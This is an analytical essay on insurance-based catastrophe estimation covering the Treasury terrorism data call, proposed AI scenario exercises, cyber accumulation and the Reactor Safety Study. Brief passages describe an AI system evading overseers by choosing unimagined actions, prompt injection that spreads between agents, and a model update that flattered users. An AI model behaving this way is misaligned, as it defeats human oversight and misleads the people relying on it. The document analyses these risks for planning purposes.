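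The models' overall results differ significantly, partly because they count different attacks. RMS's model and Touchstone exclude shootings and bombs below about 200 kilograms, on the grounds that such attacks are too small to cause catastrophic property losses, while Sunstone includes both. Mitchell and Silke call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary". They also found that all three models had changed little since launch.

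### The Treasury's yearly scenario

The federal programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with many kinds of commercial policy. After an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for those kinds of policy. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses if the industry's losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $500 million loss would pay $260 million, and the government would pay $240 million. Neither has to pay for industry losses above $100 billion a year.

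To see how this would work in practice, the Treasury describes an invented attack every year and asks insurers what they would lose. The question is part of a larger "data call", which has been mandatory since 2017. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an attack in which terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion, equivalent to ten tons of TNT, hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation.

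At the same moment, the group uses malware it planted earlier to disable a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, the third quarter after three days and the last quarter after seven days, so the average interruption is about three days.

The Treasury specifies many other details. Buildings within 100 metres of the explosion collapse, and those between 300 and 500 metres away suffer 25% damage. Insurers must assume that 40% of the workers they cover inside the zone die, that the Treasury certifies the attack, and that exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply. They leave out ransom payments, legal liability and fines.

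Each insurer then reports its total loss and how much of it policyholders, the insurer, its reinsurers and the government would each pay. It gives separate figures for cyber policies and for property and workers' compensation. The Treasury estimates that a larger insurer takes about 90 hours to complete the whole data call, which includes the scenario.

The Treasury excuses small insurers from the scenario question. Among the rest, companies with at least 99.7% of premiums responded in 2026, compared with at least 74.1% among small insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who propose the AI version, cite estimates of more than 700 participants in 2017, but that count includes small insurers, so fewer answer the scenario question. They put the federal programme's outlays at $4 million to $7 million a year, excluding the insurers' time.

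The losses reported for the Ashburn scenario total about $14.6 billion, of which about $12.9 billion comes from cyber policies. The government would pay $4.8 billion and recover it through surcharges on commercial policies. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, totaled $1.5 billion.

The Ashburn total probably overstates the cost of any one provider's failure, given the Treasury's other assumptions. The Treasury told each insurer to choose the provider whose failure would cost that insurer most. If one insurer chose Amazon and another Microsoft, the total includes losses from two failures, although the scenario has only one. Asking every insurer about each large provider would avoid this and show which provider's failure would be worst for the industry.

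The $14.6 billion is the loss if the attack happens, and the U.S. Treasury does not ask how likely that is. The figure is enough to check whether an insurer could survive the attack or how much the government would owe, but setting a premium also requires the attack's probability. If such an attack occurs once in 100 years, the average annual loss is $146 million, but if it occurs once in 10,000 years, the average is about $1.5 million. Elsewhere in its report, the Treasury gives return periods for several cyberattacks, but it took them from a commercial model rather than from the insurers' answers.

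### A data call for AI

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same kind of exercise for AI. Each year, officials would write a detailed catastrophe scenario and insurers would estimate the losses. Existing AI war games produce stories and lessons but no systematic estimates of cost, whereas insurers employ people whose job is to estimate losses. Repeating the exercise would build the skills of both officials and insurers, and the scenarios could suggest countermeasures even if the loss estimates were poor.

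Proponents of running these scenarios for AI expect critics to say that AI catastrophes, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and could trigger one another. They reply that insurers already study similar damage. This is convincing for many kinds of misuse, because a power cut costs a factory the same whether or not the attackers used AI. It is also convincing for correlated failures, because an insurer that can estimate the cost of losing a cloud provider for three days can do much the same for an AI service.

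Loss of control is harder to fit into this format. The Treasury could give insurers a timetable for restoring the cloud because engineers know roughly how to restore it. If people could not stop an AI system, the most important number would be how long it kept running. Officials would have to guess that number, and the insurers' answers would mostly reflect the guess.

Insurers would also count only what their policies cover. The Treasury cites estimates that the WannaCry computer worm of 2017 caused $4 billion in economic losses but only $60 million in insured losses. An AI catastrophe that mainly killed people without insurance could produce small insured losses. Even within the terrorism programme, a scenario of an attack on nuclear power plants produced losses above $240 billion, more than twice the amount that insurers and the government would together have to pay. An AI data call would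 need separate estimates of deaths and uninsured damage, probably from economists and public health experts.

Carpenter and colleagues also point out that insuring terrorism seemed hopeless in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving industry now does it. But the government backs that industry, and the U.S. Treasury reports that insurers and others credit the government's programme for the availability of terrorism cover. This suggests that companies will sell insurance against a poorly understood risk if someone else takes the largest losses, but it does not show that they have learned to estimate the risk.

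Finally, they argue that any policy for AI will have to grow with the technology, and that this one is cheap to try. The low cost is a good reason for a pilot, since even a modest improvement in planning could be worth more than a few million dollars a year.

Carpenter and colleagues are less convincing when they say that underwriting, the work of deciding which risks to insure and at what price, would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. In the Treasury's exercise, insurers must take the event as given, so they cannot mark a scenario as far-fetched. A long series of large losses without probabilities could just as easily increase alarm. To calm fears this way, the government would have to ask for rates as well.

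### Rounds of speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that does include estimating rates. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Relying only on the first group repeats the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. The procedure is meant to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

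In each round, an agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly rate and the average loss if it occurs, and updates its estimates for catastrophes that have already happened. The agency then publishes the account with the updated average annual loss from all these catastrophes. The method uses a compound Poisson model, in which events occur at random times and each causes a loss of random size.

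The model gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not taking part:

missed loss per year = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the underwriters' estimate of the yearly rate, ξ is their estimate of the average loss, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of the catastrophe anyway. Suppose the rate is 0.01, the loss is $50 billion and π is 0.2. The analyst misses 0.8 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.4 billion a year. With several catastrophes, the analyst's total error is the sum of these amounts.

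If π is 0.9, the missed loss falls to $50 million a year. Speculation therefore adds little for catastrophes that are already widely discussed, such as an AI-designed pandemic, and most for those that few people have considered. Carpenter and colleagues recommend another round whenever its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting one more story.

Each detail in a story makes the damage easier to estimate but the event less likely. There is almost no chance that terrorists will blow up a cargo jet over those exact coordinates in Ashburn at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The underwriters therefore have to treat the story as an example of a class, such as all attacks that disable a major cloud provider for several days, and estimate the rate of the whole class for the formula.

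Classes must not overlap either. Suppose the agency writes two stories about cloud outages, and the underwriters give each one the rate of the whole class, 0.01 a year, with a loss of $50 billion. The total expected loss would be $1 billion a year, twice the correct figure. The agency could keep raising the estimate by writing more variations on the same theme, without discovering any new risk.

### When no event corrects the underwriters

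The formula measures the gap between the underwriters' estimate and the other analyst's, which equals the analyst's error only if the underwriters are right. If the true rate is 0.001 rather than the underwriters' 0.01, the analyst missed $40 million a year rather than $400 million, and was closer to the truth than the underwriters were.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined event provides "no reality check". They allow for this by adding a random error to each loss estimate and assuming that these errors average zero, which makes the estimates less precise but keeps them right on average. That assumption would be reasonable if the underwriters' mistakes were independent. If 100 underwriters were each typically wrong by $20 billion in random directions, their average would be wrong by only about $2 billion.

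But the underwriters may make the same mistake. If they all use a damage model that leaves out $20 billion in losses at suppliers, their average will be $20 billion too low however many of them take part. This could easily happen, since insurers mostly choose among three terrorism models. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the analytics firm Moody's is also developing a tool to help insurers divide up the losses in the Treasury's scenarios. The tool would save each insurer time, but it would also make their errors more alike.

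The paper's calculation adds errors only to the losses, but errors in the rates cause another problem. People are often wrong about rare events by a factor of ten, and averaging their estimates does not cancel such errors. Suppose the true rate is 0.01, and half the underwriters say 0.1 while the other half say 0.001. Both halves are off by a factor of ten, but the average is about 0.05, five times too high, which raises the missed loss in the example from $0.4 billion to $2 billion a year. The geometric mean would give the right answer here, but only because the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

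The underwriters could also all be too anxious, as the hurricane experts may have been after the 2005 season. According to the paper, one inflated estimate could then push the total past the point at which a regulator bans or delays a technology. Separating the storytellers from the underwriters is meant to prevent this, because underwriters who did not write the story can judge it sceptically. In the model, however, they correct the exaggeration because their errors about the rate are assumed to shrink as the catastrophe gets larger. Experience with earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that these errors grow instead, because there is less evidence about the largest events.

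Hurricane modellers find out when their damage estimates are wrong, as AIR did after Hurricane Andrew. Underwriters of AI scenarios could get some of this feedback if the agency included milder events, such as a day-long failure of a popular AI service, and compared the underwriters' estimates with the claims when one occurred. The comparison would test their damage estimates better than their rates, and it would reveal little about a catastrophe that causes damage in a different way.

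### Events that nobody has imagined

An agency cannot know how much it has left out, however many rounds it runs. *Dark Speculation* takes the amount left out as given rather than estimating it. The paper also warns that people who write scenarios tend to choose events that resemble past ones, are dramatic or belong to their own field. At the Treasury's pace of one scenario a year, a decade would add only ten scenarios, while AI systems would change many times.

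Ecologists have a method that could roughly estimate how many kinds of AI catastrophe remain unlisted. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team lists 40 kinds of AI catastrophe and another, working separately, lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's list, so its 50 are perhaps half of all kinds, for a total of about 100. The two teams have found 70 between them, leaving about 30. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious cases and miss the same obscure ones. It also doesn't show how likely or harmful the missing kinds are.

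Adversaries make the unlisted scenarios more dangerous because they have a reason to look for them. Carpenter and colleagues note that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer actions they have not imagined and are unprepared to detect. Their model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random, so it does not account for this kind of deliberate choice. If a system avoids every scenario on the list, each round makes the listed events rarer but leaves the unlisted ones at least as likely as before. The total risk may then fall by much less than the agency estimates, as in Brown and Cox's example in which attackers read the ranking.

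For this reason, the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret. But outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a scenario they have not seen, and companies cannot prepare for it. One compromise would be to publish the class of event and the estimated losses, but withhold the steps an attacker could copy and the signs defenders watch for. Developers would also have to keep the secret parts out of their models' training data.

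## Cyber outages and losses that strike together

In the Treasury's Ashburn scenario, nearly 90% of the insured loss came from cyber policies, because the failure of one cloud provider stopped work at businesses across the country. Insurers call the buildup of losses from a single cause "accumulation" and estimate it with catastrophe models. Two real events, the NotPetya malware of 2017 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, have partly tested those models. AI adoption has since given businesses more shared points of failure, many of which the models leave out.

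### Why selling more policies does not help

In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If one insurer has sold each firm a policy that pays $1 million on failure, it pays $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, it pays between four and 16 claims in about 96% of years, and $20 million covers the claims in more than 99.8% of years. If all the failures have one shared cause, it pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%.

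Real portfolios fall between these extremes. If each of n policies has a yearly chance p of a claim, and the correlation between any two policies is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of claims is:

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of size:

| Policies | Average claims a year | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
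|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 100 |

When an insurer's risks are independent, growing tenfold cuts the typical variation in its losses from 31% of the average to 10%. With a correlation of 0.01 between risks, the same growth cuts the variation only from 104% to 100%.

Hurricane insurers can spread their risks by selling in other regions. Cyber insurers have to spread theirs across technologies, because companies as far apart as Ohio and Osaka may use the same operating system. If the 1,000 policyholders were split equally among four cloud providers, one provider's failure would produce 250 claims instead of 1,000, but such failures would happen about four times as often. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) offers a way to measure this kind of diversification and guidelines for choosing customers.

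Cyber insurance has been profitable overall, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), but as with hurricanes, it could still be too cheap. In the shared-cause example, an insurer that charged half the average loss would make money in 99 years out of 100.

### Simulating a cyber catastrophe

Cyber catastrophe models have much the same parts as hurricane models, but they map shared technology instead of coastline. For each insured company, modellers record its size, its industry, and the software and cloud services it uses. They look for suppliers whose failure would stop work at many other companies. The modelling firm CyberCube calls these suppliers "single points of failure", a term that S&P Global explained in its coverage of the CrowdStrike outage.

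To simulate a cloud outage, the modeller chooses a provider and a duration, finds the companies that depend on that provider and estimates their lost income. Malware causes a catastrophe only if it exploits a weakness that many companies share. The damage depends on how quickly companies install security fixes and whether they have working backups. Carrier Management (2019) described an early study by CyberCube and the broker Guy Carpenter that used 23 scenarios, each with its own frequency and severity. Lost business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider.

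For Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025), analysts ran three leading models on the same picture of the world's cyber policies, which brought in an estimated $16.6 billion in premiums in 2024:

| Model | Loss expected once in 50 years | Loss expected once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

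The highest 200-year estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, and even the lowest is more than a year's premiums. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about how many companies one event would reach. The estimates are closest for data theft, which has many past cases, and furthest apart for cloud outages, which have few. Which model gives the higher estimate also depends on the region. The Moody's figure for Asia and the Pacific is more than twice Cyence's, although its worldwide figure is lower.

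Each year without a major event is informative too, as a Guidewire director argued in the same report, but only slightly. CyberCube's model puts the yearly chance of a loss of roughly $24 billion or more at about 2%, while Cyence's puts it at 0.5%. A quiet year is only 1.5% more likely under the lower figure. Even if technology didn't change, it would take about 200 quiet years to favour Cyence's figure by 20 to one. Modellers release new versions of their models far more often than that. Between Guy Carpenter's 2023 study and this one, the range for the 200-year loss rose from $15.6–33.4 billion to $20.1–45.6 billion, partly because of new versions and partly because companies had bought more cover.

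### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the malware then spread by itself to companies around the world. Property Claim Services (PCS), which estimates industry losses, made NotPetya the first event on its list of cyber catastrophes. Insurance Journal reported in 2018 that PCS also counted losses under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mentioned nor excluded cyberattacks. A model limited to cyber policies would have left out those losses.

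There is still no agreed threshold for a cyber catastrophe. According to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), the loss-data companies PCS and PERILS use thresholds of $250 million in insured losses worldwide and $500 million in the United States, respectively. The head of CyberAcuView, the insurers' data body, said in Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* that NotPetya would have passed $500 million and that no event had done so since 2019. Today's modellers knew about NotPetya when they set their assumptions, so reproducing it is only a retrospective test of a model.

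CrowdStrike was closer to a real test. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. It withdrew the update about 90 minutes later, according to CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage*. Estimates of the insured loss followed within days. The rating agency Fitch gave the highest, in Reuters' *Insurers to see limited hit from CrowdStrike disruption, Fitch says* (2024). Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) compared its own estimate with those of two modelling firms, one of which, CyberCube, also published a slightly higher range that appears here:

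| Estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Fitch | Mid-to-high single-digit billions |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| CyberCube | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | $0.3 billion to $1 billion |

The insurer Coalition estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused losses of at most $960 million on US cyber policies, and perhaps less than $300 million (Day, 2024). PCS surveyed insurers and expected losses of at least $250 million (Carrier Management, 2024).

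The later evidence favours the lower estimates. By early 2025, Guy Carpenter wrote that losses had not grown as much as the market first expected. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, people in the industry called the financial effects negligible. But there seems to be no public total of the claims to compare the forecasts with. PERILS (2024) added accidental events to its US index from 1 October, ten weeks too late to include CrowdStrike. PCS asks insurers for updated figures every quarter (Verisk, *PCS Global Cyber*), but it produces them for subscribers.

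The frequency of such losses is even harder to judge. CyberCube said that the outage might be the largest single loss in 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance. The market used to be much smaller, so this does not mean that such losses occur once every 20 years. Cyber premiums among Guy Carpenter's clients grew by about 23% a year from 2014, a rate that makes a market about eight times larger in ten years. The same outage in 2014 might therefore have cost insurers an eighth as much and attracted little notice. Cyber modellers need to restate old losses at today's exposure, as hurricane modellers do.

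The CrowdStrike outage also exposed a gap in the models, which mostly simulated malicious attacks. Guy Carpenter said afterward that they still did not handle accidental failures properly. The estimates for the outage were therefore more a test of how well analysts could adapt the models than of the events the models already simulated.

### Longer outages

The losses stayed low partly because most policies start to pay for lost business only after a waiting period, typically four to 12 hours. Guy Carpenter says that 90% of the affected systems were working again within 12 hours, while CyberCube cites data indicating that it took 19 hours. If a company loses $100,000 an hour and its policy covers losses after the first eight hours, it would receive $400,000 for a 12-hour outage, $1.1 million for 19 hours and $16 million for a week. The week-long outage is 14 times as long as the 12-hour one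 but produces a claim 40 times as large.

No cyber event has yet shown what a long, widespread outage would cost, so insurers use scenarios. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published one of the best known, *Business Blackout*, in 2015. In it, malware damages generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. The estimated economic loss ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the insured loss from $21 billion to $71 billion, depending on how many generators fail and how long the power stays off. Trout and colleagues cite the two institutions' cyber work as an example to follow for AI because it specifies the event, how the damage spreads, the probable maximum loss and the effect on insurers' capital.

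Smaller events could also disrupt the market. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) used CyberCube's loss curve to estimate that, once every 10 to 18 years, insurers' cyber losses would be as large relative to premiums as their losses from the 2005 or 2017 hurricane seasons. No cyber year so far has come close. At those rates, however, the chance of avoiding such a year in the nine years after NotPetya was 41% to 61%, so its absence is little evidence against the curve.

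Insurers pass an unusually large share of cyber risk to reinsurers, and the ten largest reinsurers hold about 87% of the cyber reinsurance market. A cyber event that hit thousands of companies would therefore concentrate losses among a few reinsurers. If one or two of them then stopped covering cyber risk, cyber insurance could become scarce even for companies the event had not affected.

### Where AI losses could pile up

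Trout and colleagues identify six sources of accumulation, or losses that strike together, for AI agents. Of these, current cyber models cover cloud firms best. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. Insurers have simulated outages at such firms for years, but they still need to trace indirect dependence, because a company may not know which cloud its AI supplier uses.

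Cyber models could cover part of the risk from depending on AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business use, and an outage at one of them would resemble a cloud outage. Losses from an AI model that keeps running but behaves badly are harder to model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, found that it was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, and reversed the change a week later. A cyber model that measures damage by hours of interruption would not have counted this as an event.

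According to Trout and colleagues, most businesses that build AI applications keep a second provider ready. This helps if the second provider can handle the extra traffic. Suppose three providers have equal shares of the market and one fails. If all its customers switch and split evenly between the other two, each must carry 50% more traffic and could fail in turn. Simulations that treat the providers as independent would leave out these follow-on failures.

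A flaw in a shared AI tool can affect many companies at once, as the CrowdStrike failure did. For example, researchers found a weakness that could have exposed customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Cyber models can represent a faulty supplier or a data theft of this kind, but only if modellers know which companies use the tool. So far, security researchers have found most such weaknesses before criminals exploited them on a large scale.

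Some weaknesses could affect nearly all agents, whoever made them. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, and researchers have shown that such instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another. The simulations of self-spreading malware are a starting point, but they assume that victims run the same software, whereas agents might share only a tendency to follow instructions in the text they read. Nobody has yet caused a major loss this way, and developers replace their systems so often that a weakness may not last long.

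Agents can also cause losses by interacting, even when each one works as designed. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and both correctly judged it to be fake. They then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking, which left them overconfident about the safety of their system. With millions of agents buying, selling and approving payments, similar feedback could cause something like a stock market flash crash. Cyber models cannot represent this because they start with the failure of a particular product or supplier. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures caused by interactions between agents.

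Legal rulings fall outside cyber catastrophe models too. If an appeals court decided that companies are liable for whatever their AI agents promise, thousands of unrelated policyholders could face claims without any technical failure. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse.

AI could also make ordinary cyber catastrophes more frequent and more damaging. In May 2026, Howden Re expected it mainly to make attacks more frequent, with no great change in the damage from each one, because attackers were using it to speed up familiar methods. This forecast may underestimate the damage. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Many companies share those weaknesses, so an attacker with such a model could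 harm many of them at once.

### AI insurance in late 2026

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover as of March 2026. Six months later, a think-tank found that most insurers' policies were still silent and that the market had no clear standard (reported by Rosanes, 2026, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Customers' readiness is also in doubt. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

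*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers have not checked whether theirs has one. The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations regularly use AI. If a policy excludes every loss "arising out of" AI, and an employee used a chatbot to draft a faulty contract, the insurer and the customer could both claim to be right about whether the loss is covered. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

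Narrower exclusions can be hard to apply. An insurer may cover an agent's own mistakes but exclude failures at the company that supplied the underlying model. After a loss, someone has to establish whether the agent or the model's supplier caused it, and Trout and colleagues point out that this is impossible without good logs.

Low limits on policies that explicitly cover AI do not by themselves prevent large combined losses from a single event. A thousand policies with a $10 million limit each could still cost the insurer $10 billion if one event affected them all, so it also needs to limit how many of its customers depend on the same provider.

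Insurers have little else to rely on until someone builds the AI catastrophe models that Trout and colleagues want. The group thought insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030, but only if they pooled their data and research. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports an expectation that existing types of policy will absorb a few large AI losses first.

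### What an exclusion reveals

An insurer excludes a risk when it does not want to cover it at a price it thinks customers would pay. The price it needs depends on how many policyholders could claim at once, as well as on the average loss. The spread of AI exclusions therefore does not show that insurers think AI is extremely dangerous.

The 1,000 policies in the earlier example have an average total loss of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer needs about $20 million on hand. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover costs about $11.6 million, or $11,600 a policy. If the failures have one cause, the insurer needs $1 billion, and the cost rises to $90 million, or $90,000 a policy. Few companies would pay that to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer would probably exclude the risk, even though the average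 loss is the same.

An insurer might also exclude AI because it cannot tell whether the average loss is $1 million or $100 million, because its reinsurer insists, or because it plans to sell the cover separately. The absence of an exclusion is just as hard to interpret, since the insurer may consider the risk small or may not have looked at it.

Exclusions also widen the gap between insured losses and total damage, a gap that was already large for WannaCry. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurers would cover 10% to 20%, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The share was low partly because many policies gave limited cover for accidents, Fortune (2024) reported. If every policy had excluded accidents, insurers would have paid almost nothing while the companies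 lost just as much. Widespread AI exclusions would have the same effect, and would deprive insurers of the claims data they need to price the risk later.

The details of an exclusion can be more informative than its existence. An insurer that covers individual mistakes by AI agents but excludes an outage at a major AI provider is probably more worried about many losses at once than about the average agent. A price is more informative still because, unlike a refusal to sell, it can show how large the insurer thinks the average loss could be. If an insurer charges $100,000 a year for $10 million of cover and expects to make a profit, it must think the average annual loss is below 1% of the limit.

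## The Reactor Safety Study and fault trees for AI

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at a commercial power plant. No large commercial reactor had ever had one, so his team calculated the chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. The estimate was weak on failures with shared causes, which also make cyber losses happen together. Reactors have since run long enough to provide a rough check on the estimate. Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI.

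### Earlier estimates

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two earlier estimates, from the mid-1960s, that differed enormously. One contractor used the little operating data available and put the rate of major accidents at no more than one per 500 years of operation. The other estimate combined judgment with failure data and put the chance of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. Even at the higher rate, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. Regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

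By 1975, reactors of the type Rasmussen studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. From that record, the 3/T rule could establish only that the meltdown rate was below about one in 67 reactor-years. Many regulators believed the true rate was around one in a million reactor-years, and they needed another way to show it.

### One accident traced in both directions

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive fragments continue to decay. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to replace the water or the fuel will melt.

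An event tree starts with the broken pipe and splits at each safety system that could work or fail. If the emergency cooling works, the core survives. If it fails, the core melts, and the tree splits again on whether the containment building keeps the radioactivity in. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.

Engineers find the chance of each split with a fault tree, a method Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the US missile programme. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the part failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the chances of those failures where all of them must happen, and adds them where any one is enough. Adding is a good approximation when the chances are small.

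Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails 1% of the time. Either pump can cool the core alone, but both depend on one valve and one power supply. With these invented numbers, the fault tree gives:

| How the emergency cooling fails | Pump failures independent | A tenth of pump failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
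| The valve stays shut | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The power supply fails | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Meltdowns from this kind of break | One in 3.3 million reactor-years | One in 780,000 reactor-years |

If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both, that cause alone disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands. Adding a third pump would cut the chance that all the pumps fail independently to one in a million, but would hardly reduce the chance that the shared cause disables them all.

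Engineers can include a shared cause they know about, such as the power supply, in the fault tree. They have to allow for unknown shared causes with a percentage, and the result depends heavily on the percentage they choose.

Rasmussen's team examined thousands of accident paths and put the total chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team then combined the possible radioactive releases with different weather and population patterns, 140,000 combinations in all, to estimate deaths and damage. They calculated a one in 100 million chance per reactor-year of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people soon afterwards.

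The meltdown estimate surprised even Rasmussen, who in 1973 had given the AEC a rough figure of one in a million for a serious meltdown. According to Wellock, most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with shared causes. Regulators had concentrated on much larger failures, such as the sudden break of a main pipe.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure its uncertainty was larger than the factor of five that Rasmussen's team had stated.

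Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected all the rods, the figure would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these bounds, one in a billion.

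Lewis and colleagues said the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, so there was no particular reason to think the midpoint between the bounds on a logarithmic scale was right. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, 500 times higher than that midpoint. Operating experience also suggested a higher risk. A test at a German reactor had found the whole shutdown system disabled. From that one case in 659 reactor-years, NRC staff estimated that shutdown systems failed four to five times as often as WASH-1400 had assumed.

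The reviewers also found errors that overstated the risk. The team had given little credit to people's ability to improvise during an accident. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators found another way to get water to the core.

Defenders of the nuclear industry disputed the size of the risk more than the size of the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400's mean was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

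In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In a policy statement sent by its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), the NRC also told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. However, it still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, especially to compare designs and rank possible accidents. These comparisons can be useful even when the absolute numbers are wrong, if the errors affect the designs or accidents being compared about equally.

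### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

This was the combination of minor fault, small leak and human error that WASH-1400 had identified as dangerous. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding.

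WASH-1400 was less accurate about the frequency and aftermath of a meltdown. Its estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied a 2.5% chance of one in the roughly 500 reactor-years that American reactors had run by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Rasmussen's team also expected molten fuel to melt through the concrete floor eventually, but at Three Mile Island it stayed inside the steel reactor vessel, and little radioactivity escaped.

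One accident says little about the rate, however. Under the Poisson model, one meltdown in 500 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. The study's estimate is right at the edge of that range. The later record provides a better test:

| Record | Approximate reactor-years | Meltdowns expected at one in 20,000 | Meltdowns that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
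| United States to March 1979 | 500 | 0.025 | 1 |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World to 2026 | 20,000 | 1 | 3 accidents, 5 reactors |

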